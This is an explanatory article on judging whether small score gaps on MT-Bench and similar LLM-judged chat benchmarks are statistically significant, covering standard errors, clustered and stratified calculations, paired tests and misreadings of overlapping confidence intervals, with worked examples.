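# Statistical significance of small score differences on MT-Bench and similar chat benchmarks

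## What does an MT-Bench score measure, and how is it produced?

MT-Bench is an 80-question benchmark for chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. A second language model (the judge) grades each of the chat model's answers from 1 to 10, and the average grade is the chat model's score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark as a cheap substitute for asking people which answers they prefer. Researchers still report MT-Bench scores more than three years later.

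Many of the MT-Bench score gaps that papers report are small. For example, a paper might rank a new training method above an older one because it scored 7.5 rather than 7.4. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and a different set of 80 might have reversed the ranking. Tests of statistical significance check whether a gap is larger than luck alone would usually produce between two equally good models. Applying such a test to MT-Bench requires knowing what goes into the average score.

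### The questions

Zheng and colleagues wrote the questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, maths, coding, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. The questions cover common uses of a chatbot and lean towards hard cases, which separate models better. Each question has two turns, and the model receives the second prompt after answering the first. For example, one writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

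The two turns of a question can be closely linked. In one maths question, the first prompt defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), and the follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, the correct answer to the first prompt also gives the answer to the second, and 2 is the only real solution. If a model makes an arithmetic error in the first turn, it has to solve the cubic equation to answer the second.

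### From answer to grade

The model under test answers the first prompt of a question and then the follow-up, with its own earlier answer still in the conversation. A script puts each answer into a grading prompt and sends that prompt to the judge, which in 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4. The standard grading prompt contains instructions to be impartial and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so the script can extract it.

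The prompt doesn't describe what a 6 or a 9 should look like, so an 8 from one judge need not equal an 8 from another. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute grades would probably shift more than side-by-side verdicts if the judge model changed.

When scoring the answer to a follow-up question, the judge receives the whole conversation and an instruction to focus on the second answer. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the turns into separate prompts when comparing two models, but GPT-4 sometimes failed to identify which earlier answer a follow-up referred to, so they switched to showing the full conversations.

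On questions with a checkable solution, such as those in maths and reasoning, a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 as a judge even when it solved the same problem correctly if asked separately. For these questions, the judge model therefore first writes a reference answer without seeing the candidate's attempt. It then grades the attempt using a prompt that includes the reference answer and an instruction to compare the two. Zheng and colleagues tested this method on ten maths questions, with GPT-4 comparing two models' answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer, so the method greatly reduced errors but did not eliminate them, even in a category where right and wrong are unusually clear.

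### Three scores from 80 questions

A full run produces 160 grades, from which three averages are reported. The single-turn score, also called the first-turn score on leaderboards, is the average of the 80 grades for answers to the first prompts. The second-turn score is the average of the 80 grades for answers to the follow-ups. The overall score is the average of all 160 grades, and "MT-Bench score" in a paper normally refers to this one.

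For judging the uncertainty of the overall score, the right number of questions is 80, because the two grades for each question are not independent. They share a topic and a conversation, and often a mistake, as in the cubic above. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, a June 2023 blog post from the research group behind the benchmark, gives the number as "160 questions in total", which counts each follow-up separately. If the second grade always equalled the first, the 160 grades would carry no more information than 80. Real grades are less closely tied, so the follow-ups add some information, but a calculation that treats all 160 as independent will usually make the score look more certain than it is.

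The fix is to average the two grades within each question and treat the 80 results as the data. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which uses MT-Bench to test the effect of telling a model to act as an expert, also averages within each question first. This changes the uncertainty around the overall score but not the score itself, because every question has exactly two grades.

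### Grading and pairwise comparison

In MT-Bench, the judge grades one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, which Zheng and colleagues also tested on their questions, the judge sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Grading requires far fewer judgments for a long leaderboard, since thirty models need thirty rounds of grading but form 435 pairs. But it can miss small differences, because two answers that both earn an 8 count as equal even if the judge would prefer one on seeing them together. Zheng and colleagues got more ties from grading.

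"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human experts, mostly graduate students. The comparison converted GPT-4's grades into verdicts on pairs of answers and excluded ties. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures are the main reason to read an MT-Bench score as an estimate of human preference. However, they come from six models that varied widely in quality, from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4. For pairs of models close in quality, a description that also fits models a tenth of a point apart, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell to about 70%, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

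Two other widely used chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500 prompts), use only pairwise comparison. Arena-Hard-Auto's makers selected its prompts from conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Both benchmarks compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model (Li and Xu, 2026, *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*). They report a win rate in per cent, so a tenth of a point on MT-Bench has no direct equivalent on either benchmark.

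Other things being equal, more prompts mean less uncertainty, but none of the three benchmarks is large. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for documenting AI tests, classes anything below 1,000 samples as small and warns of limited statistical power, meaning a limited chance of detecting a real difference.

### The leaderboard of June 2023

LMSYS published MT-Bench scores for about thirty models in its June 2023 post. The models are long out of date, but the table is a good example of how people read such scores. A selection follows. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

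| Model | First turn | Second turn | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |
| Claude-v1 | 8.15 | 7.65 | 7.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8.08 | 7.81 | 7.94 |
| Vicuna-33B | 7.46 | 6.79 | 7.12 |
| WizardLM-30B | 7.13 | 6.89 | 7.01 |
| WizardLM-13B | 7.12 | 5.59 | 6.35 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.81 | 5.96 | 6.39 |

Claude-v1 leads GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.07 on the first turn, which over 80 answers is about six grade points in a total of roughly 650. The lead would have disappeared if GPT-4 had graded six of Claude's answers one point lower, or a single answer 3 instead of 9. GPT-3.5-turbo does better on the follow-ups and finishes 0.04 ahead overall. On Chatbot Arena, human voters rated Claude-v1 clearly higher, at 1178 against 1130.

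Vicuna-33B's first-turn lead over WizardLM-30B, 7.46 against 7.13, is larger, at about 26 grade points. It is much less obvious whether that is enough to call Vicuna-33B the better model, and the lead shrinks to 0.11 when the follow-up questions are included. Further down the full list, seven models in a row have overall scores between 6.35 and 6.43. LMSYS reported all these scores to two decimals without indicating their uncertainty, though it asked readers to treat the results as "guiding references".

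Average scores alone can't show whether a small difference is significant, because they don't show how much the grades vary from question to question. But the individual grades are public. AIMS's *MT-Bench*, an entry in a Stanford database of test results, includes GPT-4's grades for 34 chat models, along with the models' answers and GPT-4's explanations.

### What MT-Bench is used for in 2026

MT-Bench is no longer useful for comparing the strongest models. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), which proposes a harder test with much longer dialogues, reports that leading models now score above 9 out of 10, which leaves little room for their scores to differ.

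MT-Bench is now used mainly in papers on training methods, especially methods that teach a model which answers people prefer. A typical experiment trains an open model of seven or eight billion parameters in several ways and compares the scores. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, report 7.8 for their method on one model against 7.6 for the four best rivals, and a three-way tie at 6.9 on another. They rounded to one decimal, so the unrounded gap on the first model could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, even before accounting for chance. Li and Xu obtained 7.5 against 7.3 for the method they set out to improve. In Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), *Less Data, Better Alignment*, the best method scores 7.50 and the runner-up 7.42, a margin almost the same as Claude's first-turn lead in 2023.

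Yao and colleagues report a margin of ±0.05 for both scores, which describes how much the score moved when they repeated the training with four different random seeds. Every repetition used the same 80 questions, so the margin doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. *DEFT* (2026) runs MT-Bench three times per model and averages the results because GPT-4's grades vary, but it also keeps the questions fixed.

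These papers also use different judges. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4o, Li and Xu used Llama 3.3 70B, and *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* used a Qwen model. A 7.5 in one paper therefore cannot be compared with a 7.3 in another. Judge models can also become unavailable. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results because OpenAI had withdrawn the judge model used for earlier scores.

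The other main use is research on the judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another, and found that the top-ranked model depended on which of the five did the grading. Some engineers use MT-Bench without the grades. *FACT* (2026), a paper on generating text faster, for example, uses the prompts as realistic input for a speed test.

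### The statistical terms in plain words

An MT-Bench score is an average, so it doesn't show how much the individual grades vary. A model that earns an 8 on every question scores 8, and so does a model that earns a 10 on half of them and a 6 on the rest. The standard deviation measures this variation as the typical distance of individual grades from their average, which is 0 for the first model and 2 for the second.

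If Zheng and colleagues had written many sets of 80 questions in the same style, a model's score would differ a little from set to set. These scores would scatter around the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions, and the standard error is the typical distance between a score and that value. Adding questions shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation about the same, because the model's performance still varies as much from one question to the next.

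A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. For example, a hypothetical model might score 8.1 with an interval from 7.7 to 8.5. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the sampling and calculation were repeated many times, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

By convention, a score difference between two models is significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the models are equally good. Across many comparisons of equally good models, about one in twenty will therefore look significant. A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that the models are equal, since 80 questions can easily miss a real difference. Significance also doesn't imply importance, because with enough questions even a gap too small for any user to notice would be significant.

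All these terms treat the 80 questions as a sample from a larger set. The sample is not strictly random, because their authors picked the questions one by one. Someone who cared only about how a model does on these 80 questions could ignore the variation due to question selection and consider only variation in the answers and grades. But people who quote an MT-Bench score nearly always mean it as a statement about how good a model is at conversation in general, and LMSYS was already planning a version with 1,000 questions in June 2023.

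## How is a standard error computed from judged grades?

One run of MT-Bench is enough to estimate the standard error of its score. The amount that the grades vary within the 80 questions shows how far a different set of 80 would probably have moved the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the calculation for language-model benchmarks in general, and it works for judged grades too:

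standard error = s / √n

Here n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the grades. You get s by squaring each grade's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing the sum by n − 1 and taking the square root.

The √n comes from the way chance errors cancel. If a model's grades have a standard deviation of 2.39, a typical grade lies about 2.4 points above or below the model's long-run average. The model is lucky on some questions and unlucky on others, so the total of 80 grades is typically off by much less than the 191 points it would be if every such error went in the same direction. When errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The total therefore has a variance of 80 × 2.39² and a standard deviation of √80 × 2.39, or about 21 points. Dividing by 80 to get the average gives a standard error of 2.39 / √80,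 or about 0.27.

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. Cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many, which for MT-Bench would be 8,000.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives a model the following grades for its 80 first-turn answers. The grades are invented, but their distribution is plausible for a fairly good model, with mostly high grades and a few very low ones.

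| Grade | Answers | Distance from the average | Squared distance × answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | +1.775 | 94.5 |
| 9 | 22 | +0.775 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 10 | −0.225 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 6 | −1.225 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 4 | −3.225 | 41.6 |
| 3 | 4 | −5.225 | 109.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −6.225 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 2 | −7.225 | 104.4 |

The grades add up to 658, so the single-turn score is 658 / 80 = 8.225. The last column adds up to about 450. Dividing that by 79 gives a variance of 5.70, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, 2.39. The standard error is 2.39 / √80 = 0.27.

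For a 95% confidence interval, Miller adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 7.70 to 8.75. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Averages of many independent grades roughly follow this distribution even when single grades don't, though less closely when the grades are as lopsided as these. Using 1.96 also assumes that the standard deviation is known exactly. Estimating it from 80 grades adds a little uncertainty, and the usual correction (the t-distribution) raises the multiplier to 1.99 and widens the interval to 7.69–8.76. The correction makes little difference with 80 questions, but it matters with ten. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models handle language-teaching tasks, uses this correction.

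Most of the standard error comes from a few answers. The eight grades of 3 or lower are a tenth of the data but contribute 65% of the sum of squares, and the other 72 grades have a standard deviation of only 1.34. The uncertainty therefore comes largely from how often the model fails badly. It failed on eight questions but could easily have failed on five or eleven. Each failure is graded about 6.6 points lower than the other answers on average, so three more would lower the score by 0.25.

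Readers can calculate the maximum standard error from the score alone. For a given average, grades vary most when every answer gets either a 1 or a 10. An average of 8.225 would then require about 64 tens and 16 ones, with a standard error of 0.40. Miller found that Meta made a similar calculation in its technical report on the Llama 3 models, applying a formula for right-or-wrong answers to tests that also give partial credit. This tends to make the confidence intervals for those tests too wide.

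Averaging grades also treats the scale as evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 9 to 10. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes this as usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced steps. The alternative is to estimate where the judge draws the line between each grade and the next. This keeps the grades in order without assuming equal steps, but it takes more work and produces a score on a different scale.

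### Why 160 grades don't count as 160 observations

If the follow-up grades vary as much as the first-turn grades in the example, the formula with n = 160 gives a standard error of 2.39 / √160 = 0.19 for the overall score. This is too low because the formula requires independent grades, and the grades for the two turns of a question are correlated.

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. Here each question is a cluster of two grades. Miller gives a formula, long established in the social sciences, that corrects for the relationship:

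clustered standard error = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the uncorrected standard error, s̄ is the average of all n grades, and sᵢ and sⱼ are two different grades from the same cluster. The sum (Σ) counts every such pair in both orders, so each MT-Bench question contributes its product twice.

The product is positive when both grades are on the same side of the average and negative when they are on opposite sides. With an average of 8.225, grades of 3 and 2 on the same question contribute 32.5 each time, while grades of 10 and 3 contribute −9.3. If grades on the two turns were unrelated, the positive and negative products would roughly cancel, and the correction would be close to zero.

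Suppose instead that the correlation between the turns is 0.5. The average product is then half the variance, or 2.85. The uncorrected part under the square root is 5.70 / 160 = 0.036, and the correction is 160 × 2.85 / 160² = 0.018. Their sum is 0.053, so the clustered standard error is 0.23. A researcher who used the uncorrected standard error of 0.19 would report 95% intervals that contain the true value only about 89% of the time.

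The clustered figure is still lower than the 0.27 for the first turn alone. Because every cluster has exactly two grades, averaging the two grades for each question and using the simple formula with n = 80 gives the same result as Miller's formula, apart from the trivial difference between dividing by 79 and by 80. The full formula is more useful when clusters differ in size.

The mistake is much worse on benchmarks with larger clusters. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three tests:

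| Test | What forms a cluster | Uncorrected | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage, and ignoring these clusters makes the standard error a third of its correct value. With two equally variable grades per question, accounting for clusters on MT-Bench can raise the standard error by at most a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

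The same rule applies to any measurements that share a question. *TerraBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on data about the Earth, records many tool calls and output fields for each task but counts only the tasks as independent. Repeated runs of MT-Bench also form clusters, because all answers to a question share its difficulty, so the correct n is still 80 however many times a model answers.

### Standard errors from real grades

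AIMS lists GPT-4's grades for 34 models, so anyone can repeat these calculations for the models of 2023. For newer models, Zhu and colleagues published the variances needed. They had five models answer every MT-Bench question ten times, had all five grade every answer, and averaged the grades for the two turns. The standard deviations and standard errors below are calculated from those variances for the usual case of one answer per question and one judge. They leave out differences in how lenient the judges are overall, which shift all 80 grades together and so don't affect the spread.

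| Model | Score (average of five judges) | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.72 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.61 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.13 | 1.81 | 0.20 |

Stronger models have smaller standard errors because their grades bunch near the top of the scale. Papers on training methods mostly use models of about Qwen's size, so 0.20 is the more relevant figure for them. It gives a 95% interval about 0.8 points wide. The invented model's standard error is 0.23 for both turns, so its grades vary a little more than Qwen's.

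Treating repeated runs as new questions makes the standard error too small. Ten runs of Qwen produce 800 question-level grades, which would give a standard error of 1.81 / √800 = 0.06. But the runs share the same 80 questions, and the differences between those questions alone keep the standard error at about 0.14 or higher.

The "±" in a published score can mean either one standard error or a 95% confidence interval. Zhu and colleagues report Qwen's score from the GPT-5.2 judge as 6.09 ± 0.20 and label the margin a 95% confidence interval. But the standard error calculated from their variances is almost exactly 0.20 for Qwen, and the margins for most of the other models also match one standard error. The label is probably a mistake, and the 95% margin should be about ±0.40.

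### What are the 80 questions a sample of?

Every standard error so far treats the questions as a random sample, but Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand, so the calculation may not mean anything.

Miller assumes that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of possible questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper for a wider audience, explains that the average on a test's particular questions matters less than the underlying skill, which is the average over all the questions that could have been included. Conclusions that allow for the uncertainty about which questions were chosen should generally still hold on a new test with the same mix of difficulty. For MT-Bench, the population is roughly the questions that the same people might have written on another day with the same instructions. *L2-Bench*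 makes the same assumption about its 1,000 tasks.

This is a reasonable way to use the formula, but it limits what the standard error covers. If the authors' taste in questions favored one family of models, adding a thousand questions in the same taste would shrink the standard error without removing the bias. The standard error also doesn't predict how a model would do on questions from a different source. In 2023, LMSYS planned a larger MT-Bench that would add prompts from Chatbot Arena and prompts written by language models. A model's score on that mixture could have differed from its MT-Bench score by much more than 0.27.

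The alternative is to measure performance on the 80 questions alone, in which case the standard error includes only variation in the answers and the grades. For tests with right and wrong answers, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, US National Institute of Standards and Technology) calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across a broader population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

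Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the fixed-set view is rarely the right one. It suits a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only need to know those questions, or a list of famous open problems worth solving for their own sake. For most benchmarks, people care about the ability behind the answers. Wang gives the example of two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. Each model always gives the same answers, so a rerun would produce the same scores. But the number of correct answers would typically vary by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of 2 isn't reliable evidence that the second model is better.

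MT-Bench is closer to Wang's usual case than to a driving test, so the population view is the better default. A researcher who prefers the fixed-set view still has to report a standard error, and it isn't tiny. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, leaving out the variation between questions lowers it from 0.13 to 0.09 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.20 to 0.15 for Qwen. Even these lower figures are probably somewhat too high for a single judge, because they include any judge's tendency to grade particular questions harshly, which wouldn't change if the same judge graded again.

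The fixed-set standard error also takes more work to obtain, because the researcher has to run the benchmark several times. With only one grade per question, the researcher can't tell whether a 3 reflects a hard question or an unlucky answer. The ±0.05 that Yao and colleagues reported is a fixed-set standard error that also includes the variation from retraining the model. The population standard error for a model of that size is several times larger.

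### How the eight categories change the calculation

The simple formula treats MT-Bench's 80 questions as a random draw from one large pool. In such a draw, one set might contain 14 maths questions and another only six, and a model that is weak at maths would do worse on the first set. But MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, and a replacement set built to the same plan would too. This design, called stratification, removes the variation caused by a changing mix of categories, so the standard error should be a little smaller than the simple formula gives.

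The standard error that allows for it is found by calculating the variance of the grades within each category, averaging the eight variances, dividing by 80 and taking the square root. The table below assigns the 80 invented grades to categories, with most of the failures in maths and reasoning.

| Category | Grades | Average | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 9.5 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
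| Science | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 9.4 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Writing | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 9.2 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Extraction | 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 | 9.0 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Roleplay | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8.9 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Coding | 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 5, 3 | 7.8 | 2.35 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning | 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 5, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 3.30 | 1.04 |
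| Maths | 10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 6.0 | 3.62 | 1.15 |

The average variance within a category is 4.15, compared with 5.70 for all 80 grades together, so stratifying by category lowers the standard error of the single-turn score from 0.27 to √(4.15 / 80) = 0.23. The reduction is larger when the model's average grades differ more between categories, and there is none when they are equal. For the overall score, the researcher first averages the two turns of each question and then applies the same steps.

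*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, follows the same principle by keeping its component datasets fixed and varying only the questions within each one when it calculates intervals. Ignoring the categories and using the simple formula usually gives a standard error that is slightly too large, which is safer than one that is too small.

Stratification assumes that the eight categories are fixed. LMSYS chose them after studying what visitors asked on Chatbot Arena, but another team might have included translation or legal advice and left out roleplay. If the categories were also a random draw, each would be a cluster of ten questions, and the standard error would depend on how much the eight category averages differ. In the example these averages have a standard deviation of 1.47, so the standard error would be 1.47 / √8 = 0.52. Eight clusters are too few for a precise estimate,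 but this is more than twice the stratified standard error of 0.23. An interval based on 0.23 therefore applies only to these eight kinds of task in equal proportions, not to chat in general.

### Scores for a single category

Researchers often report MT-Bench results by category to show where a model is strong or weak. Each category score is an average over ten questions, so its standard error is typically √8, or about 2.8, times that of the full score. If the grades for a single turn had a standard deviation of 2.39, the category score's standard error would be 0.76.

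The multiplier for the confidence interval also rises, from 1.99 to 2.26, because ten grades give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A typical category score in the example would therefore have a margin of ±1.7 points. Averaging two turns with a correlation of 0.5 reduces the margin to ±1.5.

Categories with many failures have wider intervals. The invented model's maths score of 6.0 has a 95% interval from 3.4 to 8.6, which includes both poor and good scores. People also most want to compare models in these categories, since nearly every model does well at writing and the humanities.

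In its June 2023 post, LMSYS broke down the scores of a few models by category. It concluded that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 and Claude at coding and reasoning, and that Vicuna-13B "lags significantly behind" in extraction, coding and maths. LMSYS reported no significance test for these claims. The larger gaps may well be real, especially as all the models answered the same questions, which makes a comparison more precise than the separate intervals suggest. But comparing models in eight categories raises the chance of a false positive. If two models were equally good and the categories were independent, the probability of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

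## When is a gap of a few tenths between two models significant?

With typical MT-Bench grades, a gap of a few tenths is usually not significant. The threshold depends on the standard errors of the two scores and on how often the two models do badly on the same questions.

Model A is the invented model from the worked example, which scored 8.225 on the first turn with a standard error of 0.27. A second invented model, B, answers the same 80 prompts and scores 7.725 with the same standard error, so A leads by 0.5.

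### Two scores reported separately

If a reader knows only the two scores and their standard errors, the standard error of the gap is:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The variances add even though the gap is a subtraction, because bad luck for B widens A's lead just as much as good luck for A does. Here the standard error of the gap is √(0.27² + 0.27²), or 0.38. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this standard error, which is 0.74. This threshold and the ones below are calculated from unrounded standard errors. A's lead of 0.5 is therefore not significant. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least 0.5 about 19% of the time.

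This is an unpaired test. Miller points out that it works even if the two models answered different random subsets of a benchmark's questions. But it discards information when both models answered the same questions.

### Paired differences on the same questions

Wang compares the two situations to exams. If one candidate gets 50% on this year's exam and another got 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both took the same exam, easier questions can't explain the ten-point gap, so it is stronger evidence that the second candidate is better.

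In a paired test, the researcher subtracts model B's grade (or two-turn average) from model A's on each question and treats the 80 differences as the data. The average of these differences is the gap between the two models' scores, and their standard deviation divided by √80 is the standard error of that gap.

To see why this standard error is usually smaller, take one question. Let x be the distance of A's grade from A's average, and y the distance of B's grade from B's average. The difference between the grades then lies x − y from the average difference, and

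(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

The averages of x² and y² over the questions are the two models' variances, and the unpaired formula uses only these. The product xy is positive when both models score above their own averages on a question or both score below them. If they tend to score low on the same questions, most of the products are positive, and subtracting them makes the variance of the difference smaller.

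The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 1 if the two sets of grades rise and fall in lockstep and 0 if they are unrelated. Written with r, the standard error of the gap is:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

When the two standard errors are equal, this simplifies to SE × √(2(1 − r)). A correlation of 0.5 gives the standard error of a single model, 0.27, and lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.7 lowers it to 0.41. A's lead of 0.5 is therefore just short of significance at a correlation of 0.5 but significant at 0.7, although the scores and their standard errors are the same. A negative correlation would raise the threshold above 0.74. This could arise if one model were good at maths and bad at writing, and the other were good at writing and bad at maths.

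(One of Miller's worked examples says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance of the difference by a third. This looks like a slip, because the formula gives a half.)

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems that write software, notes that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks or from a few large reversals. Suppose two pairs of models each have a gap of 0.5 over 80 questions. In the first pair, the better model scores one point higher on 40 questions and ties on the other 40. The differences vary little, so the standard error is 0.06 and the gap is almost nine times that. In the second pair, the better model scores five points higher on 13 questions, five points lower on five, and ties on the other 62. The standard error is now 0.26, and the gap just misses significance. If two of the 13 wins had been ties, the gap would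 have been 0.375.

Nicholls (2016), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2*, gives an example from computational chemistry. Method A averages 5.0 over ten test systems and method B averages 4.0, each with a 95% margin of ±1.0. The unpaired test requires a gap of 1.41, so A's lead isn't significant. But the separate margins don't show how A and B compared on each system. Suppose A did better on all ten. If the methods were equally good, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand, the same as getting ten heads in ten coin tosses.

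### How correlated are the grades of two chat models?

Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. This implies a correlation of 0.5 if the two models have equal standard errors. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A gap must then be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, and 8 points in a typical paired test.

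Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the rule might not carry over to judged grades. MT-Bench correlations may be at the lower end of Anthropic's range or near its middle. Two models' grades can move together only because of the lasting difficulty of the questions, since each model's luck with a particular answer is independent. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, differences between questions account for only about half the variance in grades from a single run. Even if two of those models found exactly the same questions hard, their grades would correlate at only about 0.5. A judge that grades certain questions harshly for every model would raise the correlation somewhat, but 0.7 looks optimistic for a single run.

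The table shows the gap needed for significance when both models have the same standard error. The first two rows use the invented grades, and the last two use standard deviations calculated from Zhu and colleagues' variances.

| Grades like those of | Standard error of each score | Unpaired | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, first turn | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
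| Invented model, both turns | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, both turns | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.2, both turns | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Using the t-distribution's 1.99 instead of 1.96 would raise the paired thresholds by about 0.01.

### The first-turn gaps of 2023

On LMSYS's June 2023 leaderboard, Claude-v1 led GPT-3.5-turbo by 0.07 on the first turn, and Vicuna-33B led WizardLM-30B by 0.33. The calculation here assumes that all four models' grades had the same standard deviation as the invented model's, 2.39.

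On that assumption, neither gap is significant at any of the correlations in the table. Claude's lead would be significant only at a correlation above 0.99, which is out of the question for two models from different companies. Vicuna's lead would need a correlation of about 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be significant only if the standard deviation of the grades were about 1.5 or lower, which seems unlikely for single-turn grades of open models from 2023 because those models often failed. A paired test on GPT-4's published grades would settle the question without any assumed figures.

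### Overlapping intervals can hide a significant difference

Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is significant. Many readers treat an overlap as proof that the difference isn't significant, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes in its list of 25 common misinterpretations. When Nicholls showed scientists a chart of two results with overlapping error bars and a significant difference, a large majority called the results statistically equivalent.

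Requiring two 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test of significance because it adds the two margins of error together. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its score, so if the standard errors are equal, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors. The unpaired test requires a gap of only 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, standard errors. The multiplier is √2 rather than 2 because chance seldom pushes one score to the top of its range and the other to the bottom at the same time.

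In the invented example, the two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 1.05, but a gap of about 0.74 is already significant under the unpaired test. Suppose B had scored 7.325 instead, 0.9 below A. Its interval, 6.80 to 7.85, would overlap A's, 7.70 to 8.75, even though equally good models would show a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

Requiring 95% intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing at the 5% level. *Contrasting Diversity Values* (2013) simulated pairs of samples from identical populations, and in a typical set of 10,000 simulations the 95% intervals failed to overlap only about 0.5% of the time. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to reproducing a 5% test. For reading charts with ordinary 95% intervals, *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives the rule that a difference is about significant when the overlap is half the distance from a score to the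 end of its interval.

These shortcuts apply only to independent results. When two models answer the same questions, their separate intervals don't show how correlated the scores are, and the difference can be significant even if the intervals overlap a lot. In the example, with a correlation of 0.7, a gap of 0.45 would be significant even though each model's score would lie well inside the other's interval. Cumming and Finch (2005), in an earlier article also called *Inference by Eye*, illustrate this with scores from the same people before and after a treatment, which correlate at 0.85. The interval on the average change is much narrower than the interval on either average. Cumming and Finch recommend charting the difference with its own interval.

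If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant however the scores are correlated, provided the intervals are sound.

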